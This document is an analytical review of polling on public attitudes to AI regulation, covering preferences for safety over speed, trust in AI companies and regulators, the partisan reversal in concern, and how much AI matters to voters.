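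Most people polled support AI safety rules that would slow development. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 percent said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9 percent disagreed. When Gallup asked a similar question about keeping safety rules, 80 percent agreed.

But willingness to accept a slowdown is a weak test of what people would sacrifice, because most already think AI is moving too fast and may see the delay as a benefit. A tougher question would be whether they would still support a slowdown if it meant waiting longer for something they want, such as a cure for a disease that AI might have found sooner.

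Support also depends on the alternative offered. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels to choose between pairs of policies (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). "Standards" meant mandatory safety and security measures for the most advanced models. The "ban" would apply to any system more powerful than today's until research proved such systems safe.

| Choice | First option (%) | Second option (%) | Not sure (%) |
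| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards or no regulation | 78 | 8 | 14 |
| Standards or a ban | 66 | 21 | 13 |
| A ban or no regulation | 63 | 17 | 20 |

Sixty-three percent chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21 percent chose it over standards, so campaigners for and against a ban could each truthfully say that most voters agree with them. Similarly, 57 percent chose to keep a data centre out of their area when the alternative was one with no AI rules, but only 38 percent did when the alternative came with safeguards.

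The wording favored the standards option, which mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, while the no-regulation option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. But the wording can't account for most of the 42-point swing in support for the ban. Many people who choose a ban seem to want some kind of protection, and they choose a milder form when it is available. After an AI disaster, demand for a ban might therefore depend heavily on whether anyone was offering credible standards instead.

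### Safety against innovation in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) tested the trade-off with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. This lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice. The experiment took place in December 2025 with 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

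Each person read short, balanced accounts of what AI could do for and against people in the workplace, policing and warfare, then compared nine pairs of proposed regulations. The regulations differed in three ways:

- whether their purpose was to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation
- whether governments or technology firms would write them
- whether they would apply nationally or internationally

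People chose proposals aimed at safety 56 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for proposals aimed at innovation. The other two features affected people's choices only about a quarter as much.

That gap understates the preference, because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same purpose. In those pairs, a safety proposal wins half the time whatever people think of safety. If $p$ is the percentage of wins for safety when it competes directly with innovation, then

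$$0.43 \times 50 + 0.57 \times p = 56$$

which gives a $p$ of about 60.5. So safety beat innovation by roughly 60 to 40, a clear win but far from the 8 to 2 in the Fox News poll.

The two results are not strictly comparable. The innovation proposals were still regulations, so nobody was choosing unregulated development, and the experiment pooled Americans with people in countries where the preference was weaker. Careless answers also move any conjoint result closer to 50–50, and 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding attention check. But the preference was only slightly stronger among those who passed, so carelessness is not the main reason for the narrower margin. The simple polls may also exaggerate how strongly people feel, because their questions are entirely about safety, which was only one of three features in the experiment.

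The preference for safety over innovation was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weaker still in India. In China, the effect was in the same direction but was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Yet Chinese respondents were among the most supportive of regulating AI in general, scoring 5.6 on a 7-point scale against 5.4 in the United States, so wanting regulation doesn't always mean wanting to put safety ahead of innovation.

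People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly than others did, while left–right ideology made no difference. A disaster may strengthen this preference by making AI look riskier, but the experiment compared different people at one moment, so it can't show how someone's choices change when their view of the risk changes. It also didn't include questions about a pause or a ban.

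### Sponsors and easy agreement

Groups with a stake in the answer commissioned or published several of these polls, and may have chosen questions likely to produce alarming answers. For example, the Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), published by the campaign group Demand Progress, asked in September 2025 whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. Of the adults surveyed, 63 percent said yes. Almost any technology could be dangerous in somebody's hands, so that answer reveals little about what people want done.

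Advocacy groups can also overstate poll results. The consumer group Public Citizen's memo *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) says that American voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". That is hard to reconcile with Quinnipiac's poll, in which only 30 percent chose even a temporary stop.

The AI Policy Institute's figures show little sign of being inflated, and are often lower than independent pollsters' figures on roughly comparable questions. The institute found 21 percent support for a ban when the alternative was standards, while Quinnipiac found 30 percent support for a stop when slowing down was an option. The institute found 78 percent support for mandatory standards, while Quinnipiac found 86 percent support for independent ones. The samples and questions differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that the institute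 is neutral, but it makes sponsorship an unlikely explanation for the public's caution.

A more serious problem is that these questions are easy to agree with. Some respondents click "yes" to everything, and even careful ones find it hard to object to a precaution that sounds sensible. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, but only 21 percent of the same sample preferred the ban when the alternative was standards. The two proposals are not identical, but much of the 61-point gap probably arises because the first question offered no alternative.

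In Bryson Gillette's poll, too, some of the people who knew least about current AI may have agreed with nearly every approach listed. Heavy regulation and an immediate pause were the two most popular approaches in this group, but 39 percent also supported unrestricted development.

People don't agree with every proposal, though. In the AI Policy Institute survey, only 59 percent supported national-security testing of the most capable models, and 55 percent supported coordinating standards with other countries. Caution also won easily when Fox News used a forced choice, which gives respondents no single proposal to agree with. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly ran the Fox News survey, selecting voters at random from a national file.

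The independent polls therefore make it very likely that most Americans prefer caution to speed. They are weaker evidence of how much people would sacrifice for it, because their questions also tend to give safety as the reason for going slowly and rarely name a concrete loss. Quinnipiac's four-option question, which made people choose between slowing down and stopping, is a more useful baseline for measuring change after a disaster than its question on safety standards. The share who chose stopping was 30 percent and could rise a long way, while support for standards is already 86 percent and has little room to rise.

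## Trust in AI companies and in those who would regulate them

Most Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards. Most also distrust the people who run those companies and doubt that the government can regulate AI well.

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked how much trust people had in the leaders of AI companies. Three percent had a lot, 21 percent some, 29 percent not so much and 45 percent none at all. *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026) reports a similar result from Pew, that only a small share of US adults trust the heads of tech companies to do what is best for the public.

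Naming individual tech leaders doesn't seem to increase trust. A poll by CNBC and Generational Lab, described by TechSpot, asked people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine named tech leaders to act responsibly on AI. At least 65 percent distrusted each of them. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, at 35 percent.

A general question about trust may not distinguish between different doubts. Respondents to YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a one-question poll from 13 November, gave the leaders of major AI companies one overall rating. But someone might think these leaders are honest and still doubt that they can control what they build. The survey in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) had separate questions on whether AI's creators put safety over profits and whether they can control all current and future versions of an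 AI. An accident that nobody could have foreseen would mainly damage confidence that the creators can control AI. If a company had skipped safety tests to launch sooner, people would also have reason to doubt its motives.

### Companies that build AI and businesses that use it

Gallup has asked since 2023 whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In 2026, 27 percent trusted them "a lot" or "some", down from 31 percent in 2025 but above the 2023 and 2024 levels.

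Most businesses that use AI don't build it. Banks use it to screen loan applications, for example, and employers use it to sort job applicants. A person could trust their bank with AI and distrust the company that made the system, or the reverse. Gallup's 27 percent is close to the 24 percent who trust AI company leaders, but people may distrust the two groups for different reasons.

If an AI system running part of a power grid failed, people might blame the developer for a faulty model or the electricity company for installing it without enough testing. A pollster who tracked trust in only one of them could miss most of the reaction. Pew Research Center asks about both kinds of company together, as US companies that "develop and use" AI. In both 2024 and February 2026, 59 percent of respondents had little or no confidence in these companies to act responsibly.

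People may also trust the technology more than its makers. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 35 percent of Americans trusted AI and 58 percent trusted it little or not at all. The 35 percent is 11 points higher than the share who trusted AI company leaders in the Quinnipiac poll. The two polls used different samples and questions, but Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) also reports that people trust AI's makers less than AI.

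Distrust doesn't stop people from using AI. About half of US adults use chatbots, according to Pew. After a disaster, many people might turn against AI companies but keep using their products, so usage figures would be a poor guide to trust.

### Strong demand for rules, weak faith in the rule-makers

In Pew's February survey, 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. A month earlier, Fox News (2026) found that 63 percent of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that has changed little since 2023. Most Americans also doubt that government policy will ensure AI is used appropriately (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*).

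Yet 91 percent told Quinnipiac that it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 74 percent called it very important. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), 68 percent said there was too little regulation of AI and 8 percent said too much. If the Annenberg and Pew figures both describe the whole public, at least 35 percent of Americans want more regulation from a government they don't expect to regulate well.

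These views are compatible, because people can want a government to act without expecting it to. Some may lack confidence in the government because they think it has done too little. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who wants more rules for AI, complained in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) that the government would "allow these companies to do whatever they want".

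People may also prefer a regulator they distrust to no regulator. Without one, they would depend on AI companies to restrain themselves, and most people don't trust the companies either.

It also helps that the most popular proposals don't name a rule-maker. The 86 percent who supported "independent" safety standards in the Quinnipiac poll didn't have to say who should write them. When Fox News asked voters in 2025 who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the tech industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. So 61 percent chose some part of government, but they were split over which part. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment suggests that people care less about who writes the rules than about what the rules are for.

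Neither main US party has a clear advantage in public trust on AI. In late September 2026, AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21 percent the Republican Party and 39 percent neither. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 51 percent of voters said Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent said Republicans would. That left only 3 percent for other answers, so Fox News probably didn't offer "neither" as an option. If so, many voters who chose a party had little confidence in it. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found a small Democratic lead in October, with many people unsure or trusting neither party.

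President Trump would also start from a weak position if an AI disaster happened during his term. In the AP-NORC poll, 31 percent approved of his handling of AI and 67 percent disapproved.

Confidence in government is a less stable baseline than it appears from the totals, because it depends partly on who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, Republicans became more confident in the government's ability to regulate AI, while Democrats became much less confident. An election could therefore change these figures even without an AI disaster.

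### Why earlier trust should matter after a failure

After an AI disaster, hardly anyone could check for themselves what had gone wrong or whether it might happen again, so people would have to decide whose explanation to believe. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) compares this kind of trust to relying on a weather forecaster. A forecast of a 5 percent chance of rain is not much use in deciding whether to take an umbrella unless you trust the forecaster. Similarly, people who trust an AI company might accept its assurance that it has fixed a fault, while people who distrust it might suspect a cover-up.

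Psychologists have two main theories about how bad news changes trust.

The asymmetry principle, that trust is easier to destroy than to create, comes from *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993). Slovic and his colleagues gave people 45 pieces of imaginary news about the management of a nuclear power plant and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in the managers. When Eiser and White reanalysed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7, bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average and good news raised it by 3.07. Falsified records and drunk employees were among the most damaging items, while giving a local board the power to close the plant was among the most reassuring.

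Slovic's explanation was that bad events are easier to notice, because an accident or a lie is a specific incident, while a day of safe operation at a plant is barely an event.

The rival theory is that people interpret news through the attitudes they already have. Many people disliked nuclear power before Slovic's study, so bad news may have affected them more because it confirmed what they believed. To test this, White and Eiser told participants about six good and six bad events, set in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news had the larger effect on trust in the nuclear industry, while good news had the larger effect in the pharmaceutical industry.

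*Trust in Risky Messages* (White, Pahl and colleagues, 2003) describes two experiments on food additives that had similar results. In the first, with 235 participants, only people who already had a negative attitude distrusted reassuring messages. The second, with 252 participants, was about a vitamin, which people tend to like, and positive messages changed people's views of the risk more than negative ones did.

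Mathew White worked on all of these experiments, but other researchers have found the same pattern. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys on the nuclear and food industries. People who distrusted an industry beforehand trusted it less than others did after both bad and good news. In the nuclear survey, they also judged the good news to be less positive than others did.

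The two theories may each be right about different people. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Those with clear views for or against it interpreted events to fit their views. Among people in the middle, bad news had more effect than good news. Slovic had also recognised that existing trust or distrust affects how people interpret events.

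Since most Americans distrust AI company leaders, both theories predict that bad news about the companies would outweigh good news for the public as a whole. The theories differ on the 24 percent who have at least some trust. A disaster could quickly destroy that trust if the asymmetry principle is right, but if existing attitudes matter more, many of these people would treat the disaster as an exception or blame someone else. The half of Americans who answered "some" or "not so much" may be the most easily swayed, if they resemble the people with middling views in the British survey.

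Low trust might also be a result of disliking AI rather than a cause. *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003) found that people's attitudes to GM food shaped their trust in sources of information about it, not the reverse. If AI is similar, trust levels before a disaster could still help predict who would turn against it afterwards. But restoring trust in the companies wouldn't necessarily make people more comfortable with AI.

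How a company handles a failure could matter as much as the failure itself. In another experiment on nuclear power, Eiser and White compared mistakes that managers admitted with mistakes they hid. Trust fell most when managers missed a real danger and concealed it. It fell much less when they admitted they had been wrong to ignore warning signs, even though ignoring them had led to a toxic leak. Trust rose when managers shut down the plant and warned residents about what turned out to be a false alarm.

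One organisation's mistake can also reduce trust in others in the same field. In another study, Eiser and White found that when a doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, people lost trust in that doctor and, to a smaller extent, in doctors generally. A company that hid an AI failure might therefore damage trust in its competitors too.

These results are preliminary, and the experiments used imaginary events. People may not accurately predict how they would react to a real disaster with deaths and weeks of news coverage. Surveys that measured the same people's trust before and after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident are a better test.

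### How much trust is left to lose

Trust in AI company leaders is low, but polls could still detect a further drop. The share with at least some trust is 24 percent, and a typical poll can detect a change of about 5 points. Confidence in the federal government has more room to fall, since 36 percent of voters in the January Fox News poll had at least some confidence in its ability to regulate AI.

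The share of people who distrust AI company leaders also doesn't measure how strongly they distrust them. The table compares Quinnipiac's results with two hypothetical outcomes after a disaster. In one, 20 percent of the public move from "not so much" trust to "none". In the other, 12 percent move from trusting the leaders to "not so much".

| Trust in AI company leaders | September 2026 (%) | Distrust hardens (%) | Distrust spreads (%) |
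| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lot or some | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Not so much | 29 | 9 | 41 |
| None at all | 45 | 65 | 45 |
| **Little or none** | **74** | **74** | **86** |

If a fifth of the public went from having not much trust to having none, a headline figure of 74 percent that combines the two groups would not change. The shift could still matter in practice, because someone with not much trust in a company might believe its account of an accident if outside experts confirmed it, while someone with no trust at all might suspect the experts too.

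Distrust of how businesses use AI has become both more common and stronger among young Americans. Gallup found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 percent in 2025 to 20 percent in 2026, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. The group in between stayed at about 40 percent, perhaps because people who lost some of their trust replaced those who lost the little they had. Among adults of all ages, the share with at least some trust fell by only 4 points.

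## How party and ideology divide opinion on AI

In both 2023 and 2026, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Over those three years, Democrats became more worried and Republicans less so, and the two changes cancelled out.

### How the parties changed places

Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about AI in daily life when Pew first asked in 2021, and they still were in 2023. By June 2025, the two parties were equally concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). A year later, Democrats were more concerned, according to the latest figures in Roser's comparison.

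| More concerned than excited | 2023 (%) | 2025 (%) | 2026 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 46 | 51 | 56 |
| Republicans | 59 | 50 | 49 |
| **Democrats minus Republicans** | **−13** | **+1** | **+7** |

The figures for each party include independents who lean towards it. The 7-point gap in 2026 is unlikely to be due to sampling error. Republicans who stopped being mainly concerned seem to have become ambivalent, since only about one in ten Republicans was mainly excited in 2026.

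Some of the change in each party's level of concern could come from people switching parties. If a Democrat who is relaxed about AI becomes a Republican, the concerned share rises among Democrats and may fall among Republicans, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI. Pew's separate snapshots can't show how often this happened.

YouGov found a similar reversal in concern that AI would cause the end of humanity. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this, according to *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were.

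In both series, worry on the left rose by 20 points relative to the right. In Pew's data the two sides moved by equal amounts in opposite directions, while in YouGov's nearly all of the change was among liberals. Several differences between the polls could explain this. YouGov asked about extinction and grouped people by ideology, while Pew asked about daily life and grouped them by party. YouGov's latest survey also followed a series of public warnings about rogue AI agents, and Pew's June survey was too early to reflect them.

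### Similar demands, different levels of alarm

The parties are much closer on what to do about AI. In its June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute called partisan differences "negligible". Democrats and Republicans differed by 5 points on mandatory safety standards and by 1 point on whether companies should wait to build AI smarter than humans until they can control it. Republicans were slightly more supportive of a formal review of new models before release.

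Other polls found large gaps. In September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The table also includes a question on the pace of AI from YouGov's *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high* (2026).

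| Question | Poll (2026) | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favour formal review before release | AI Policy Institute, June | 64 | 66 | −2 |
| Want a guaranteed "off switch" | AI Policy Institute, June | 88 | 83 | 5 |
| AI is developing too fast | YouGov, May | 77 | 68 | 9 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 80 | 58 | 22 |
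| Risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September | 53 | 29 | 24 |

People can want a precaution without being alarmed. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 52 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, but 83 percent wanted an off switch, so at least 31 percent wanted the switch without being more concerned than excited.

The gap on "very serious" is partly a difference in intensity. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that most Americans across the political spectrum took the risks seriously in the same poll, so many Republicans presumably thought the risks were serious but not very serious.

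The Annenberg poll asked whether the government "has done" too little, too much or about the right amount, at a time when Donald Trump was running it. A Democrat and a Republican who wanted the same rules could answer differently because one distrusted Trump, so the answers don't directly measure how much regulation people want. This makes it more striking that most Republicans also said "too little". Their share rose from 53 percent in the spring to 58 percent in the summer, and the Democratic share from 77 to 80 percent, but both changes are within the margin of error.

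The word "regulation" may also put some Republicans off. In focus groups described in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), conservatives accepted government regulation grudgingly because they mistrusted bureaucracy, but were more receptive to specific measures. Liberals liked the specific measures too, though some worried that companies would flout them or that the government would enforce them badly. Pollsters are therefore likely to find a wider party gap when they ask about "more regulation" than when they ask about a specific measure such as an off switch.

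The small gaps between the parties in the AI Policy Institute's poll are less certain than they look. About 339 of its 1,007 respondents were Republicans. If the poll included about as many Democrats, the margin of error for each gap is roughly 10 points. The results can rule out a 20-point division over the off switch, but a 10-point division is still possible.

A second poll also found that most Republicans want safeguards. In May 2026, the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked 750 Republican voters how the government should oversee advanced AI. Seventy-one percent wanted the law to require independent security testing, 17 percent preferred voluntary testing by companies and 12 percent wanted no testing standards.

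Some of ARI's other questions told respondents what Trump thought. When told that he was considering a plan for government testing, 77 percent supported it. Mentioning Trump could easily have raised that figure, but the 71 percent who wanted mandatory testing answered a question that didn't mention him, so Republican support doesn't seem to depend on his approval.

### Divisions among Republicans

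Republicans disagree more among themselves when asked to weigh AI safety against competition with China. Politico's *Poll* (2026), from May, separated Trump's 2024 voters into those who identify with his Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement and those who don't. It asked whether they would put safe, well-regulated AI first even if China developed AI faster, or develop AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards.

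Among Trump voters outside the MAGA movement, 54 percent chose safety. MAGA voters split evenly, with 42 percent on each side. Few poll questions describe a loss so plainly. The result suggests that MAGA voters' support for safeguards is much weaker if they think China would benefit.

The two groups also differed on jobs. Forty-two percent of MAGA voters thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, compared with 51 percent of other Trump voters. Fifty-five percent of MAGA voters thought the administration had done enough to ensure that the US leads the world in AI, compared with 43 percent of other Trump voters and 26 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate.

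Only 13 percent of Trump voters, though, said the federal government should stay out and let the market decide. About three in four wanted either strict regulations or broad principles for companies to work out. That combined figure includes support for fairly weak oversight, so it doesn't mean that three in four want strict rules.

Republicans view AI more favourably than other voters. In April 2026, Fox News found that 53 percent of Republican voters, and 57 percent of those who identify as MAGA, had a favourable opinion of AI, while 61 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of independents had an unfavourable one. But in Gallup's survey, the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41 to 35 percent between 2025 and 2026, the largest fall of any political group.

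### Why Democrats became the more worried party

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats until recently, and in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, left–right ideology made no difference to whether people preferred safety to innovation. So being on the left doesn't automatically make people more cautious about AI, and recent American politics is a more likely cause of the reversal.

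**Elite cues.** Party leaders can change their supporters' views through elite cues, which are signals of what their side thinks. Trump has signaled fairly clearly that he supports AI. In December 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described his support as "de facto GOP orthodoxy", although his former strategist Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Josh Hawley were warning against the technology. The split between MAGA and other Trump voters fits this explanation, since the people closest to Trump politically are also closest to his position on AI, though they may have favored that position before they heard it from him.

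Democratic leaders gave a much less consistent signal. In March 2026, Senator Mark Warner called a proposal by two prominent left-wing colleagues to stop building AI data centres "idiocy", according to *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (Axios, 2026). *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that the party still had no unified plan for AI in September.

Democratic politicians have since talked about the subject far more. Mills and Curi report that 21 possible Democratic candidates for president in 2028 nearly quadrupled their mentions of technology on the social network X between January and mid-October 2026, according to an analysis of nearly 30,000 posts. The count covers more than AI, since data centres and school phone bans were among the most common subjects.

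This surge came too late to have started the reversal. The share of Democrats who were mainly concerned had already risen from 31 percent in 2021 to 51 percent by June 2025. Politicians may have noticed their voters' worries and repeated them. Democrats could also have reacted against Trump's enthusiasm without a signal from their own leaders.

Republican opinion on data centres shows that party leaders have limited influence on their voters' views. Trump's AI plans call for building more infrastructure, and in the summer a White House official accused Democrats of wanting to "stifle innovation", according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). Yet in the Annenberg panel, Republican opposition to new local data centres rose from 39 to 54 percent between spring and summer 2026, while Democratic opposition rose from 57 to 69 percent. However, Republicans heard conflicting messages,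 because activists with ties to the conservative Tea Party movement opposed Trump's allies on the issue.

An experiment could test the influence of cues by telling a random half of Republicans what Trump thinks of a proposal. Polls that tell everyone, as ARI's did, can't separate the effect of the cue from the appeal of the policy.

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares confidence in the government and in AI companies under two presidents, the Democrat Joe Biden in 2024 and the Republican Donald Trump in February 2026.

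| Little or no confidence in | Party | 2024 (%) | 2026 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | Democrats | 54 | 74 |
| | Republicans | 70 | 61 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Democrats | 59 | 65 |
| | Republicans | 60 | 53 |

Democrats went from being 16 points less distrustful of the government than Republicans to 13 points more distrustful, a swing of 29 points. The change of president is the obvious explanation. In an earlier Pew survey, from March 2025, 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 54 percent trusted the European Union, so they evidently hadn't lost faith in regulators in general.

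The swing on companies was less than half as large, at 13 points. A new president doesn't directly explain it, because the companies stayed the same, but perhaps many people now see AI companies as Trump's allies. The Washington Times (2026) reports a poll in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a reputation score 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. By 2026, the gap was 12 points, and similar gaps had grown for Nvidia and Meta.

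This explanation only partly fits the timing of the change in general concern. Republican concern fell by 9 points between 2023 and June 2025, five months after Trump took office, and then barely moved. Democratic concern rose by 5 points over those two years and by another 5 in the following year, while Trump was still president. Something during Trump's term, and not just his taking office, must have worried Democrats.

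While Trump is both president and leader of his party, it is hard to separate the effect of a party holding the presidency from the effect of cues from its leader. A future Democratic president who strongly supported AI would provide a better test.

In the Annenberg survey, Democrats expected more harm from AI than Republicans did in most areas, but the gap was much wider in some areas than in others. The table shows the share of each party that expected AI to have a negative impact over the next 10 years.

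| Area | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The environment | 58 | 37 | 21 |
| Employment and jobs | 66 | 50 | 16 |
| Education | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| Accuracy of online news | 57 | 45 | 12 |
| Privacy and data security | 74 | 65 | 9 |
| Children's safety online | 66 | 57 | 9 |

Democrats worry more than Republicans about AI's effect on the environment, as expected given that the environment divides the parties on many other issues. Republicans seem more responsive to national security. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported controls on AI exports, and 65 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats supported national-security testing. In the AP-NORC survey, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give high priority to economic growth and competition with China, as Ortutay and Sanders report,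 but most people in both parties wanted the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control.

Democrats may also have more to fear from AI at work. Bove (2026), in *AI anxiety is mostly a blue state problem*, reports that the US counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that in spring 2026, half of employed Democrats worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 32 percent of employed Republicans.

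But the mix of jobs in a county changes slowly, so exposure alone can't explain why Republicans were the more worried party as recently as 2023. It could have contributed to the shift since then if the threat to jobs became more convincing.

The rise in concern among young adults, who lean Democratic, also can't explain much of the reversal. If under-30s make up 25 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans, their 13-point rise in concern since 2023 would add about 3.3 points to the Democratic average and 2.0 to the Republican average. That difference would account for only about 1.3 points of the 20-point swing between the parties.

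The change of president best explains the reversal in trust in government, but no single explanation fits the reversal in general concern well. Trump's support for AI probably reassured some Republicans and alarmed some Democrats, while the threat to jobs gave Democrats another reason to worry.

### How a shallow division affects the baseline

A person's party is still a poor guide to their feelings about AI. If the two parties were equally large, guessing that everyone in Pew's 2026 survey is mainly concerned about AI would be right 52.5 percent of the time. Guessing that Democrats are mainly concerned and Republicans are not would be right 53.5 percent of the time. Knowing people's party would improve the guesses by only 3 points even on whether the risks are "very serious", the question that divides the parties most in this section's comparison.

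Many people also haven't decided which party they agree with on AI. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In the AP-NORC survey, only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

But opinion divides sharply when a question names politicians. When the Annenberg survey asked whether Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight issues tested, but about three times the partisan gap on whether the government has done too little. Matt Levendusky, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said of AI that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do".

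Democrats and Republicans could therefore react similarly or differently to an AI disaster, depending partly on whom their leaders blamed. They have reacted similarly to data centres, with opposition rising by similar amounts in both parties. But if Democrats blamed Trump for lax rules and Trump blamed a hostile foreign power, the disaster could become a partisan issue, as COVID-19 did, and divide people who had wanted the same safeguards beforehand.

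A narrowing gap would also be easy to misinterpret, because a smaller share of Republicans is alarmed to begin with. If a disaster persuaded half of the people in each party who don't yet consider the risks very serious, the share who do would rise from 53 to about 77 percent among Democrats and from 29 to about 65 percent among Republicans. The gap would halve, from 24 points to 12, even though the disaster had persuaded the same proportion of doubters in each party.

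A useful baseline needs recent, separate figures for each party, because Pew's 2023 figures predate the 20-point swing that had taken place by June 2026.

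## How firmly people hold their views on AI

In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2 percent expected extinction and also made AI a top issue. That is about 7 percent of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5 percent of everyone else. Because these estimates come from rounded figures, the real difference could be zero.

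Many of these voters may never have thought about extinction until the pollster asked, in which case we could learn little from their answers about how they would react to an AI disaster. Or they may sincerely believe in the danger but feel that it is remote. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters while they see no effect on their own lives. A spring survey of 1,099 adult citizens by YouGov (2026) fits this explanation: 61 percent expected AI to affect society a lot, and 19 percent expected it to affect their own life a lot. If the danger does feel remote to voters, a disaster could quickly make it feel urgent.

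### How much AI matters to voters

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. The November 2026 midterm elections tested AI's salience. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

Polls gave very different figures, depending on the question. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports two polls from October. The New York Times and Siena let voters name any issue, while Reuters and Ipsos asked for the most important problem facing the country. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). NBC asked in an exit poll how big a factor AI and data centres had been (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*).

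| What voters said | Poll (2026) | Share (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI or data centres are the most important issue for my vote | New York Times/Siena, October | under 0.5 |
| AI drove my vote | Cygnal, November | 1 |
| AI is the country's most important problem | Reuters/Ipsos, October | 3 |
| AI is one of my top two issues | The Argument, May–June | 6 |
| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in my vote | NBC exit poll, November | 56 |

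NBC didn't ask people to rank AI against other issues, so someone who voted mainly on prices could still call AI a major factor. Its question also covered data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity bills or water use.

The low figures make people look more indifferent than they are. In a separate New York Times/Siena poll of battleground states, less than 1 percent named AI, but crime, gun policy and racism ranked even lower, and few people would conclude from this that Americans don't care about crime.

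Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, in which people name the problem in their own words, has no category for AI. The closest one, the advancement of computers and technology, drew 1 percent or less every month from April to September 2026. Because that level is so low, a jump after an AI disaster would be easy to see.

A jump in public concern after an AI disaster might not last. Shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, 55 percent of US voters rated gun policy extremely important to their vote. Four months later, Gallup (2022) found that the share had dropped by 17 points. Congress had passed a gun law in the meantime, which may have persuaded some voters that the problem was less pressing.

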